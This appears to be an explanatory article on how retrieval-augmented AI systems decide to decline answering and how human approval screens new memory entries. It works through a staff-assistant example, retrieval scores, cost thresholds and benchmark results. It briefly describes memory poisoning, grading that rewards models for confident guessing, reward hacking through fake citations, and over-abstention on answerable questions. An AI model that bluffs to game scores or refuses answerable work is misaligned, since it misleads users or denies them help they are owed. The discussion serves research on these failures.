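# Declining to answer and human approval of new entries in AI systems that store and retrieve knowledge

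## What do these systems store, and where do the two controls act?

A language model can answer a question from its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call what it can state this way its parametric knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program around the model first searches a collection of text and gives the model the results along with the question. Companies use RAG because a model's weights contain nothing about events after training or a firm's private documents. Many of these systems now also write to the collection they search, saving facts about a user, records of finished tasks, or instructions for repeating a job.

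A collection like this is a knowledge store. Answers drawn from it go wrong when its text is false or when it lacks the text needed to settle a question. Two controls limit these errors. The system can abstain, declining to answer when its evidence is too weak. The system's owner can also require human approval, so that a person must accept each new entry before it takes effect.

For example, a company might run a staff assistant whose knowledge store holds the company's policies on travel, expenses and leave. Employees type questions, and the assistant answers from those policies. It also saves notes from its conversations, and all staff share the notes.

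### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages, usually no more than a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) long, according to the primer in Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. It then indexes each passage, often in two ways, so that a search can find it quickly.

One index matches words. Its usual scoring rule, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, with more points for rarer words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a word's weight as the logarithm of the number of passages in the store divided by the number that contain the word. In a store of 10,000 passages, a word found in 10 of them counts about ten times as much as a word found in 5,000. Repeating a word also raises a passage's score, but with sharply diminishing returns.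 At a typical setting, ten occurrences in a passage of average length score just under twice as much as one. BM25 also marks down long passages, which would otherwise score higher simply because they contain more words.

The other index works on meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text. The default length is 1,536 numbers for the smaller of the two current models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers. Texts on related subjects get lists that lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

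cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is the passage's. The program treats each list as a geometric arrow. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both arrows' lengths. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

Each index can find passages that the other misses. Anthropic gives the example of a search for "Error code TS-999" in a technical support database. Embeddings may bring up passages about error codes in general and miss the one containing that code, while a keyword search finds the exact string. Conversely, an employee's question about "accommodation abroad" shares no words with a passage on "overseas hotels", so only the embeddings will connect them. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings.

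When a question arrives, the program may first rewrite it into one or more search queries. It retrieves many candidate passages from the indexes, and a slower, more accurate model re-ranks them. The program then drops duplicates and puts the top few passages into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. The language model writes an answer from these passages, ideally citing a source for each claim.

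Two features of this process cause problems later. First, a search for the five closest passages returns five passages even if nothing in the store answers the question, and they may look relevant. A system can set a minimum score, but a passage on the right subject can meet it without containing the answer. Second, splitting a document separates passages from their context. Anthropic gives the example of a passage reporting that a company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter, where the company's name and the quarter appeared only elsewhere in the filing.

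Both happen to the staff assistant when an employee asks what she may spend on a hotel in Berlin. The store holds the policy for domestic travel, but nobody loaded the one for travel abroad, which sets a limit of £150 a night for Germany. The top passage reads "Staff may book a room up to £120 a night without prior approval", but its heading, "Travel within the UK", ended up in a different passage. The model answers £120. The employee books a worse room than she needed to, but the wrong answer misleads only her on this one occasion.

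### From a conversation to a saved note

Memory is the part of a knowledge store that the system itself writes and keeps between sessions. It does not include the text the model sees during a single conversation, which disappears when the conversation ends unless something saves it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory by ownership. A system that only reads a curated set of documents neither owns nor changes them. Once it saves facts that shape later responses, somebody has to be able to trace, correct and delete those facts.

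Memory adds a step to the loop above. After answering, or while doing a task, the system saves information that later searches can retrieve like any other passage. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes the result as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In the managing step, a well-designed system summarises entries, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. A write is therefore any addition, change or merger of entries, and any of these can introduce a false statement into the store.

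These systems store roughly three kinds of entries. Facts are statements the system can use without recalling where it learned them, such as "Finance wants itemised hotel receipts." Records of past tasks describe what happened on a particular occasion. For example, on 3 March the assistant helped someone file a claim for a trip, and finance sent it back because a receipt was missing. Saved procedures are instructions for repeating a task, such as the steps for filing an overseas claim. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the three as what is known, what happened and how to act.

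The technical names, which come from cognitive psychology, are semantic, episodic and procedural memory. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces their use for language models to a framework called CoALA, which borrowed the division from the psychologist Endel Tulving. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) treats the division as a useful idealization even for people, since memories of one kind gradually turn into another. Software does something similar. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date on three separate days, and the system may then save a single fact about which format the user prefers. This step is useful but can introduce errors, because the new entry is more general than any of the records behind it.

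The kind of entry also affects how much harm an error can do. A model may weigh a false fact against other passages and reject it, but a system carries out a faulty procedure, possibly with access to email or payments. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that saved procedures need stricter guarantees than passive information does.

The wrong note comes from a chat a week after the Berlin question. Another employee mentions that her manager let her spend £180 a night there because a trade fair had filled the cheaper hotels. The assistant saves "Hotel limit in Berlin: £180 a night." Everything in the conversation was true, but the note leaves out the trade fair and the manager, so it looks like company policy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this failure, in which a summariser with full permission to write can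 turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact.

Every employee whose question retrieves that note can now get the wrong figure, for as long as the note stays in the store. If the assistant had kept separate notes for each employee, the note would mislead only the person whose chat produced it, though it could do so repeatedly. Lin and colleagues point out that a bad entry can also spread from one user's memory to an organisation's. Nobody in the Berlin case meant any harm. In memory poisoning, someone exploits the same persistence by deliberately getting false or harmful content saved so that it affects later sessions.

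### Where the two controls sit

Abstention acts after the system retrieves passages and before the model replies, when something has to judge whether the passages are good enough to answer from. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a retrieval system in seven stages and place abstention at the sixth, generation, where the model should abstain or ask for clarification if the evidence is insufficient. For the first Berlin question, a good response would have been that the available policies give a limit for the UK only, which would also have told the employee what to look for.

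Human approval is one kind of write-time check, a test by a program or a person that an entry must pass before the system saves it. A reviewer who saw the £180 note next to the conversation behind it could have rejected it or added "one-off exception during a trade fair". An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from and who or what caused the system to save it. Without provenance, a reviewer can do little more than judge whether the entry sounds plausible.

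Approval cannot help with the overseas policy that nobody loaded, because there is no entry to review. Abstention can handle that case, but it depends on which entries approval lets through. Suppose the assistant correctly declines questions about hotels in Berlin, and then the false £180 note enters the store. The note matches the next such question almost word for word, so it ranks first in retrieval, and it gives a definite figure. A check that tests only whether the retrieved text supports an answer will pass it, and the assistant will give a wrong answer with a citation instead of correctly saying that the policies do not cover the question.

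The assistant's answers can also affect what it stores. If it saves summaries of its own conversations, the £120 answer, which it should have declined to give, can become a note about Berlin. In Du's formal version of the loop, what the system does at each step depends on what it reads from memory, and the next state of memory depends on what the system just did, so an error can carry over into later steps.

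Approval also cannot catch entries that become false after they are saved. A reviewer can correctly accept a note in March that a new policy makes false in June. Ding and colleagues call a system that accurately recalls such an outdated note "confidently wrong".

### Abstention and safety refusal

Systems also decline dangerous or improper requests, and the wording can be nearly identical. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built matched questions to separate the two kinds of refusal. One template is a question about how to find a target's phone number. A fictional target has no number to find, but a real and sensitive target may well have one, which the system should withhold.

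A practical test for distinguishing abstention from refusal is whether adding a document to the store would allow the system to answer. Adding the overseas travel policy would make the Berlin question answerable, so declining it was abstention. If an employee asks for a colleague's medical history, no added document would make the request acceptable, and refusal may be right precisely when the store holds the answer. Usage varies in the literature, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) applies "abstention" to ambiguous questions, limits of knowledge and safety alike. For a knowledge store, the useful sense is the narrower one of declining because the system lacks adequate evidence.

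Counting abstentions means sorting real responses into these categories, and some are hard to place. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which concerns questions about images, has a separate label for generic refusals that give no clear reason, such as "I can't help with that." It counts a hedged answer as an attempted answer, even when the response also contains refusal language. That seems right, since an employee who reads "I'm not certain, but the limit is probably £120" will book at £120.

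### Four measurements

Suppose employees ask the staff assistant 1,000 questions in one month. It answers 800, 720 of them correctly, and declines 200. In the same month it proposes 100 notes. A program saves 50, discards 20 and sends 30 to a person, who accepts 10. Of the 60 notes now in the store, 6 should not be there.

| Measure | Meaning | In this month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of questions that the system answers instead of declining | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
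| Selective accuracy | Share of correct answers among the questions that the system chose to answer | 720 of 800, or 90% |
| False admission rate | Share of admitted entries that do not belong in the store | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Review burden | Share of proposed entries that go to a person | 30 of 100, or 30% |

Coverage and selective accuracy are of little use without each other. An assistant that answered only its ten easiest questions could have 100% selective accuracy but only 1% coverage. Even together, the two measures don't show whether the assistant was right to decline the questions it did. If the policies contained the answers to 80 of the 200 declined questions, those 80 were cases of over-abstention, and someone has to compare the declined questions with the documents to find them.

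The write side has the same structure. A company can drive its false admission rate to zero by saving nothing, or push almost all the work onto people by having them review every note. The 10% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of the notes that were saved, not of the bad notes proposed. If 30 of the 100 proposed notes were bad, the checks let through 6 of those 30, or 20%.

The rate of bad entries also depends on whose admissions are counted. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) use the term "false promotion" and count only the entries that a program saves without a person. If 2 of the 6 bad notes were among the 50 that the program saved, and the other 4 were among the 10 that the reviewer accepted, the false promotion rate would be 2 of 50, or 4%. It would not include the reviewer's mistakes.

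None of the four measures weights a note by how often searches retrieve it. A wrong note that no search ever retrieves counts as much as the Berlin note, which comes up every time somebody plans a trip there.

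## When is declining the right response?

Besides answering or declining, a system with weak evidence can search again, ask the user what they meant, answer the part it can support, or pass the question to a person. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the evidence or the question.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) sorted such defects into six kinds: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for an opinion or prediction. They used language models to add each kind of defect, at three strengths, to questions that had clear answers. The mild versions test for over-abstention, because a system should answer despite a mild defect and decline only when the defect is clear or severe.

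### Problems with the evidence

When no retrieved passage contains the answer, the system should search again before it declines, because the first search may have missed the right passage. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. Their default search missed the passage behind the question for 9% of the questions that the wiki could answer. In the Berlin case, a second search for "overseas accommodation" would take little effort, but it would find nothing. The staff assistant should then decline and name the team that keeps the travel policies. However, more searching is not always safer. In the same study, models allowed up to two further searches declined less often on questions they could not answer.

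Partial evidence usually calls for a partial answer. Suppose an employee asks what she may spend on a hotel and dinner in Leeds, and the store holds the £120 hotel limit but nothing on meals. The assistant should give the limit and say that it found no meal allowance. A partial answer can mislead, however, when the missing information could reverse it. If she asks whether she may book a £115 room at a particular hotel, and the policy refers to a list of approved hotels that isn't in the store, "Yes, that's under the limit" may be false. The assistant can still give the limit, but it should decline to approve the booking. Muhamed and colleagues describe a related case in which someone asks for a city's average income and the text gives only two people's salaries. A system can report the two salaries, but it can't calculate the city's average from them.

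Old evidence may still be correct. If the store's only mileage rate dates from April 2024, the assistant should look for a newer one. If it finds none, it can give the old rate with its date, or send the question to finance when a large claim depends on it. For a trip in May 2024, the old rate is the right answer. Thakur and colleagues recommend that a system allow for possible changes after the dates its documents and training data end, unless a user asks about a past version.

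When two policy pages give different limits, £120 and £140, their dates may show that one replaced the other. If they don't, the assistant should give both figures with their sources and pass the question to the policy's owner, who can also correct the store. Silently picking one figure is worse than declining, because the employee cannot tell that the pages conflict.

False evidence is the hardest case because the text can look correct. The assistant can catch the false £180 note about Berlin only if another passage conflicts with it or its recorded source is a chat. A cautious assistant would not state a company limit based on a chat note alone.

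### Problems with the question

"What's the limit in London?" could refer to hotels or meals. If the two readings have different answers, the assistant should ask which one the employee means, or give both if that is quicker. If another program sent the question, there may be nobody to ask, so the assistant should state which reading it used.

Some questions rest on a premise that the store contradicts. For example, an employee may ask how to claim the meal allowance for a day trip when the policy restricts it to overnight stays. The assistant should correct the premise and cite the passage. Muhamed and colleagues class this reply as a refusal, even though it tells the employee what she needs to know. They also class replies as refusals when no passage could settle the question, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful if the text gives only their dimensions. In these cases, a system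 can supply the facts and leave the judgement to the user.

Other questions rest on premises the assistant cannot verify. For example, an employee may ask how many days of carer's leave she can carry into next year when nothing in the store mentions it. The company may have introduced carer's leave last week, or it may not offer it at all. The assistant should reply that it found nothing about carer's leave and suggest asking HR, rather than tell her that the company doesn't offer it.

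### Why premise denial is not abstention

Thakur and colleagues call that last mistake premise denial, which means asserting, without support, that the thing a question asks about does not exist. Their main example is copper horse armor, an item in Minecraft. They gave models the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and the wiki did not cover copper horse armor until July. In the question, a player asks how many armor points this armor will provide. The correct number is 4, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

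One model, Gemma 4 31B, abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, made up a figure of 8 points. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor in case the player had meant that.

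Qwen3's reply makes two false claims about the game, that the item does not exist and that it gives no protection. The reply can be mistaken for caution because it points to a gap, but a wiki copied in March cannot rule out an item added in July. Thakur and colleagues would count the denial as unsupported even if it were true, because the model had no way to check it.

The harm a wrong reply does depends on who receives it. A player who has just picked up the armor will know that the reply is wrong. Thakur and colleagues point out that an AI agent that takes the reply as input may not notice. An employee who has only heard a rumour of carer's leave may not notice either. If the assistant tells her that carer's leave does not exist, she will probably stop looking, whereas "I found nothing about it" gives her a reason to ask HR.

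A system can properly deny a premise when its evidence rules that premise out. If the store holds the complete and current list of approved hotels, and the Grand is not on it, the assistant can state that the Grand is not an approved hotel. The denial is justified because the list is complete; a search that found nothing would not be enough. Thakur and colleagues did not warn models in their prompt that the game might contain items newer than the models' knowledge. Such a warning might prevent some denials, but the researchers did not test one.

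### A threshold for answering

After searching again and asking back, a system may still have an answer that is probably right but not certain. Whether it should give that answer depends on the costs. Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost c, and let declining cost a. If the answer is right with probability p, then:

Expected value of answering = p − c(1 − p)

Value of declining = −a

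Answering is better when p − c(1 − p) is greater than −a. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > c − a, so the system should answer only if

p > (c − a) / (1 + c)

Suppose a right answer about the hotel limit is worth 1 point, a wrong answer is worth −4, and declining is worth 0. The threshold for answering is then a 4/5, or 0.8, chance of being right. At a 90% chance, the expected value of answering is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the assistant should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the assistant should decline.

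| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Cost of declining (a) | Answer only above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Declining inconveniences users whenever they must then look elsewhere. If an employee has to wait a day for finance to reply, the penalty for declining, a, might be 0.2, and the threshold for c = 4 falls to 3.8/5, or 0.76. If declining is as bad as giving a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

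The rule predates language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* dealt with machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a pattern instead of guessing. Chow's rule is to reject when the probability of the most likely reading falls below a threshold set by how bad an error is compared with a rejection. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cite Chow for what they call the classic approach of penalising errors.

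The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 90% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. If c = 4, it answers because 90% is above the threshold, and its average score is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Real models make this mistake. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions and told them the penalty for errors. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

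A second difficulty is that the harm from a wrong answer differs between users, and the system rarely knows how large it is. An employee who is given too low a hotel limit books a worse room, while one given too high a limit may have to pay the difference herself. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with every threshold between 0 and 1, so it does little to determine when a system should decline.

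The rule also omits the option of asking a clarifying question. Suppose the question about the limit in London is equally likely to refer to hotels or meals. Guessing then has an expected value of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 when c = 4. If a clarifying question carries a penalty of 0.1 for the employee and raises the chance of a right answer to 95%, asking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is higher than that of either guessing or declining.

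### Which knowledge counts?

The probability of being right also depends on which sources the system may use. Suppose an employee back from Warsaw asks which currency to use on her expense claim. The policy requires the local currency of the country visited, but no document in the store names Poland's currency. A system that may also use what the model learned in training can answer that it is the złoty.

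If the supplied passages do not support an answer but the model's own knowledge does, the assistant should decline under the rule in RefusalBench, because Muhamed and colleagues judge whether to answer by the passages. UAEval4RAG, another benchmark, applies a similar rule to a whole database. Thakur and colleagues report that some of its questions concern news too recent for the database to contain. Under their own rule, an assistant that knows the answer should give it even if the passages do not support it, because they require it to decline only when the documents and the model's parametric knowledge together cannot support an answer.

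Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied the stricter rule to three commercial products, one of them sold by their own company, CustomGPT.ai. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. They used those 18 questions as "canaries" and penalised any answer to them, even a correct one. Over three runs, one product answered canaries 53 times and got 33 right, which would have earned credit under a rule that allows parametric knowledge. Even under that rule, the product should probably have declined, because with a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, it would have lost 80 points for its 20 wrong answers and gained only 33 for its right ones.

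The argument for the stricter rule is strongest for private facts. A model's weights may contain what UK employers commonly pay per mile, but the employee needs to know what her own employer pays. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, a system that answers correctly from its model's weights will also make things up when the weights hold no right answer. The stricter rule also lets a reader trace every answer to a document. It suits company policies, contracts and patient records, where the documents are the authority.

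Restricting a model to the supplied context can make it decline unnecessarily. When Thakur and colleagues tested their own questions with RefusalBench's prompt, which imposes this restriction, models declined many that were answerable. A broader rule that also allows general knowledge makes more sense for programming help or study, where documents supplement what the model knows. A system can also combine the two rules by labelling its sources. For example, the assistant could cite the policy for the local-currency requirement and add that the złoty comes from general knowledge.

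The broader rule is harder to test, because testers must show that the answer is missing from the model's weights as well as from the documents. Thakur and colleagues wrote their 300 unanswerable questions from wiki pages created after March 2025 and compared that date with the models' published knowledge cut-offs. They also asked the models these questions without retrieval, and the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 19.8%. Its knowledge cut-off predates all of those pages, so they attribute the score to good guesses based on older game rules.

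A player could reasonably guess the answers to some of the 300 questions, such as whether the new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. Thakur and colleagues still require abstention, since neither the old wiki nor the model's training establishes the answer. Under the threshold rule, however, a well-calibrated model that was 95% sure should answer. Requiring abstention makes sense where someone will treat the reply as documented fact, but elsewhere a guess labelled as a guess would be more useful.

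### How scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the terms above, c and a are both zero, so any chance of being right justifies a guess.

Suppose the staff assistant had guessed on the 200 questions it declined that month and got 40 right. Its accuracy over all 1,000 questions would have risen from 72% to 76%, but its wrong answers would have tripled from 80 to 240. With a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, its score would have fallen from 400 to −200.

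In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint of the 2026 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this central to their argument about why models state falsehoods with confidence. They start with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would produce some, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

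Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers choose between models partly by their test scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer, because an abstention always scores zero and any answer with some chance of being right has a positive expected score. The result also applies to RAG, because when a search finds no clear answer, the grading still rewards a guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

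The published version adds an example from OpenAI's own models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to the preprint, rejects the idea that a model chooses to guess. It argues that a model only ever computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of what it generates but not the need to generate something. The premise is true, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and both training and instructions can make it more or less likely. In experiments in the published version of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more when the question offered more credit for abstaining.

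The reply's argument about capability is more persuasive. If nothing inside a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, rewarding abstention will not teach it when to abstain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a missing ability and a bad incentive as causes but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs, which helps isolate the effect of the incentive.

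Human ratings, which developers use to train models, add to the incentive that benchmarks create. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that using language models as graders makes the problem worse. Changing the benchmarks would leave both pressures in place.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats a baseline rate of hallucination as guaranteed, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, holds that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain. OpenAI is right in principle, since a system that declines every question makes no false statements. The practical issue is how many questions a system must decline to reach a tolerable error rate.

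### Scoring with penalties

The preprint's remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. The instructions would be to answer only if more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This penalty comes from setting a = 0 in the threshold rule and solving for c. The formula gives a penalty of 9 for a threshold of 0.9 and 3 for a threshold of 0.75. The preprint lists the second penalty as 2, but the published version has 3.

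Kalai and colleagues call such questions "open rubric". They show that penalizing errors creates the same incentive as giving partial credit for declining. If a right answer earns 1 point, deducting 3 points for a wrong answer has the same effect as awarding 0.75 points for declining. In both cases, a guess scores better on average than declining only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether penalties would make a safety measure more attractive to developers. The measure has a model answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, it cut GPT-5's errors but also lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores also rose. The experiment changed the scoring and the prompts but not the training, so it is more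 direct evidence of what developers would prefer than of what models would learn.

Stating the penalty has a separate effect from imposing it. When the testers applied a penalty of 1 without telling GPT-5, and without the consistency check, it scored 0.05, compared with 0.18 when they told it. Telling a model the penalty therefore tests whether it can adjust to stated stakes. In their product test, do Rosario and colleagues deducted 4 points for a wrong answer without telling the products, because they wanted to measure how each one behaves as sold. The hidden penalty is the more realistic test for a company choosing a staff assistant because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions.

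## How does a system tell that its evidence is not enough?

Most methods give each question a score that should be higher when the system is more likely to answer correctly, and the system declines any question that scores below a cut-off. The score can come from the search, the passages, the model's own confidence or a drafted answer. These sources differ in how much computation they need and in which errors they miss.

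### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose the staff assistant drafts answers to ten questions and gets seven right. A score ranks the ten from most to least promising, and the wrong drafts come third, seventh and ninth. The company can choose how far down the ranking the assistant should answer.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
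| Top 2 | 20% | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Top 6 | 60% | 5 | 1 | 83% | 17% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 6 | 2 | 75% | 25% |
| All 10 | 100% | 7 | 3 | 70% | 30% |

Answering only the top six raises selective accuracy from 70% to 83%, but it leaves out two right answers, ranked eighth and tenth. Risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off, and a lower curve means a better score. A perfect ranking of these ten drafts would keep risk at zero up to 70% coverage, while a random ranking would leave it at about 30% at any cut-off.

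The curve shows the available trade-offs, and the penalty for a wrong answer determines which one to choose. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, answering six questions earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, more than any other cut-off. If it loses 4 points, answering only the top two is best.

Researchers often summarize a ranking with one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten drafts form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer ranks higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.62, compared with an average of 0.5 for random ranking.

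### Retrieval scores

The easiest signal to obtain is the similarity score, which the search has already computed. The developer sets a minimum score, and the system declines to answer if no passage reaches it. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, filter passages this way.

A passage can be similar to a question without containing the evidence to answer it. A question about hotel costs in Berlin and a passage about hotel costs in the UK differ in little but the country, so they score as close. Holdcroft and colleagues tested how well the top score predicts whether a search succeeded, using 11 search methods on 28 sets of questions. They counted a search as successful if it returned at least one relevant document. On ordinary searches by topic, the top score reached an AUROC of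 about 0.75 with the better search methods. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where recognising a relevant document takes reasoning, it reached only 0.52 to 0.61.

They found that the gap between the first score and the 25th was a better signal than the top score alone. If one passage scores far above the rest, the search has probably found something specific. If all 25 score about the same, it has probably found only the right subject. They then had a language model answer 1,384 BRIGHT questions using the top five documents, and 63.5% of its answers were right. Among the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, 65.8% of answers were right, so a cut-off on that score barely improved accuracy. Among the 10% with the largest gaps, 74.1% were right.

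The gap takes almost no extra computation, but even in the tenth of answers with the most promising gaps, one in four was wrong. The gap can also be misleading when the store is small. If the staff assistant has only one passage about hotels, that passage will stand out for every hotel question, including the one about Berlin.

A cut-off that works on one collection may not work on another. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compared three scores for spotting questions that were on topic but unanswerable. The scores came from embeddings, a re-ranking model, and a small model that finds the likeliest answer phrase in a passage and compares it with "no answer here". The phrase-finding model was best on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.63 for the re-ranker. The re-ranker was best on MS MARCO, which uses real search queries, with 0.83 against 0.70.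 Each model did best on the dataset it had been trained on, so a company needs labelled examples from its own store before it can trust any cut-off.

### An instruction to decline

A developer can add a sentence to the prompt, such as "If the passages do not contain the answer, say that you don't know." This needs no labelled data or extra model, and it works reasonably well when the evidence is missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models and found that it works much less well when a passage is false. A false passage still contains an answer, so the instruction to say "I don't know" does not apply.

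Other parts of the prompt can cancel the instruction to decline. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-chat a plain prompt with three worked examples, one of them a refusal, and it declined 76% of the questions whose evidence was missing. When they used SuRe, a more elaborate method that has the model summarise the passages in support of candidate answers, the rate fell to 1%. They attribute the drop to SuRe's assumption that the passages always contain an answer.

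Shortening passages can make a system decline questions it has enough evidence to answer. When *Signed but Steerable* kept only the three best sentences of the context, the system ran almost three times as fast. But it declined 43% of answerable questions instead of 13%, although 96% of the shortened texts still contained the answer. The cuts may have removed surrounding sentences that showed what the answer referred to.

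An instruction also gives the developer no cut-off to adjust. Rewording "if you don't know" as "unless you are certain" will probably make a model decline more often, but nobody can predict by how much. The same wording can affect models differently. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found large differences in over-abstention between models, with smaller ones such as Llama 3.1 8B tending to decline questions they had the evidence to answer.

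### A separate judge of the passages

A developer can ask a separate model, rather than the one that writes the answer, whether the passages are good enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it need not be true.

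The definition allows a reader to combine facts but not to invent links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to tell where Bob was born, unless the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. If the context contains several plausible answers, it must also provide a way to choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it enough.

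Sufficiency differs from entailment, which means that a text supports one particular answer. A judge of sufficiency doesn't need a proposed answer, so it can work before the system has written anything.

Joren and colleagues tested automatic judges on 115 pairs of questions and contexts that people had labelled. They made the pairs hard by including text that was closely related to the question but did not answer it. The best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro with written instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label on 107 of the 115 pairs (93%). Without the example, it agreed on 87%. Because the sample is small, the true rate with the example could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

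The judge adds a model call to every question. To save money, Joren and colleagues used a smaller model in their later experiments, FLAMe, which was 88% accurate. FLAMe cannot process long texts, so they split each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if any piece was. This can miss an answer whose parts lie in different pieces, as could happen with the sentences about Bob and Alice.

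Even a perfect judge of sufficiency would pass the false £180 note, though it would correctly reject the UK policy.

### The model's own confidence

A model can also rate its own answer. Joren and colleagues asked commercial models for their two most likely answers, each with a probability, and kept the more likely one. This method, which they call P(Correct), takes one call per question. For models they could run themselves, they used a method called P(True), which takes at least 25 calls per question. They sampled 20 answers to each question, then asked the model five times whether the answer was correct, and used the share of "correct" verdicts as the probability.

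A simpler way to use repeated samples is to measure how often they agree. The system asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and groups the answers by meaning. If eight of the ten give the same figure, the score is 0.8. The smallest version of this is the check in which GPT-5 answered twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's internals, and it requires labels only to choose a cut-off. But the system must be able to recognise that "£120" and "a hundred and twenty pounds" are the same answer.

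Comparing repeated answers is a good way to expose invented details, because a model that is guessing a birthday will often guess a different one each time. It works poorly for errors that come from the passages. If the assistant has the UK policy in its prompt and is asked about Berlin ten times, it will probably answer £120 every time.

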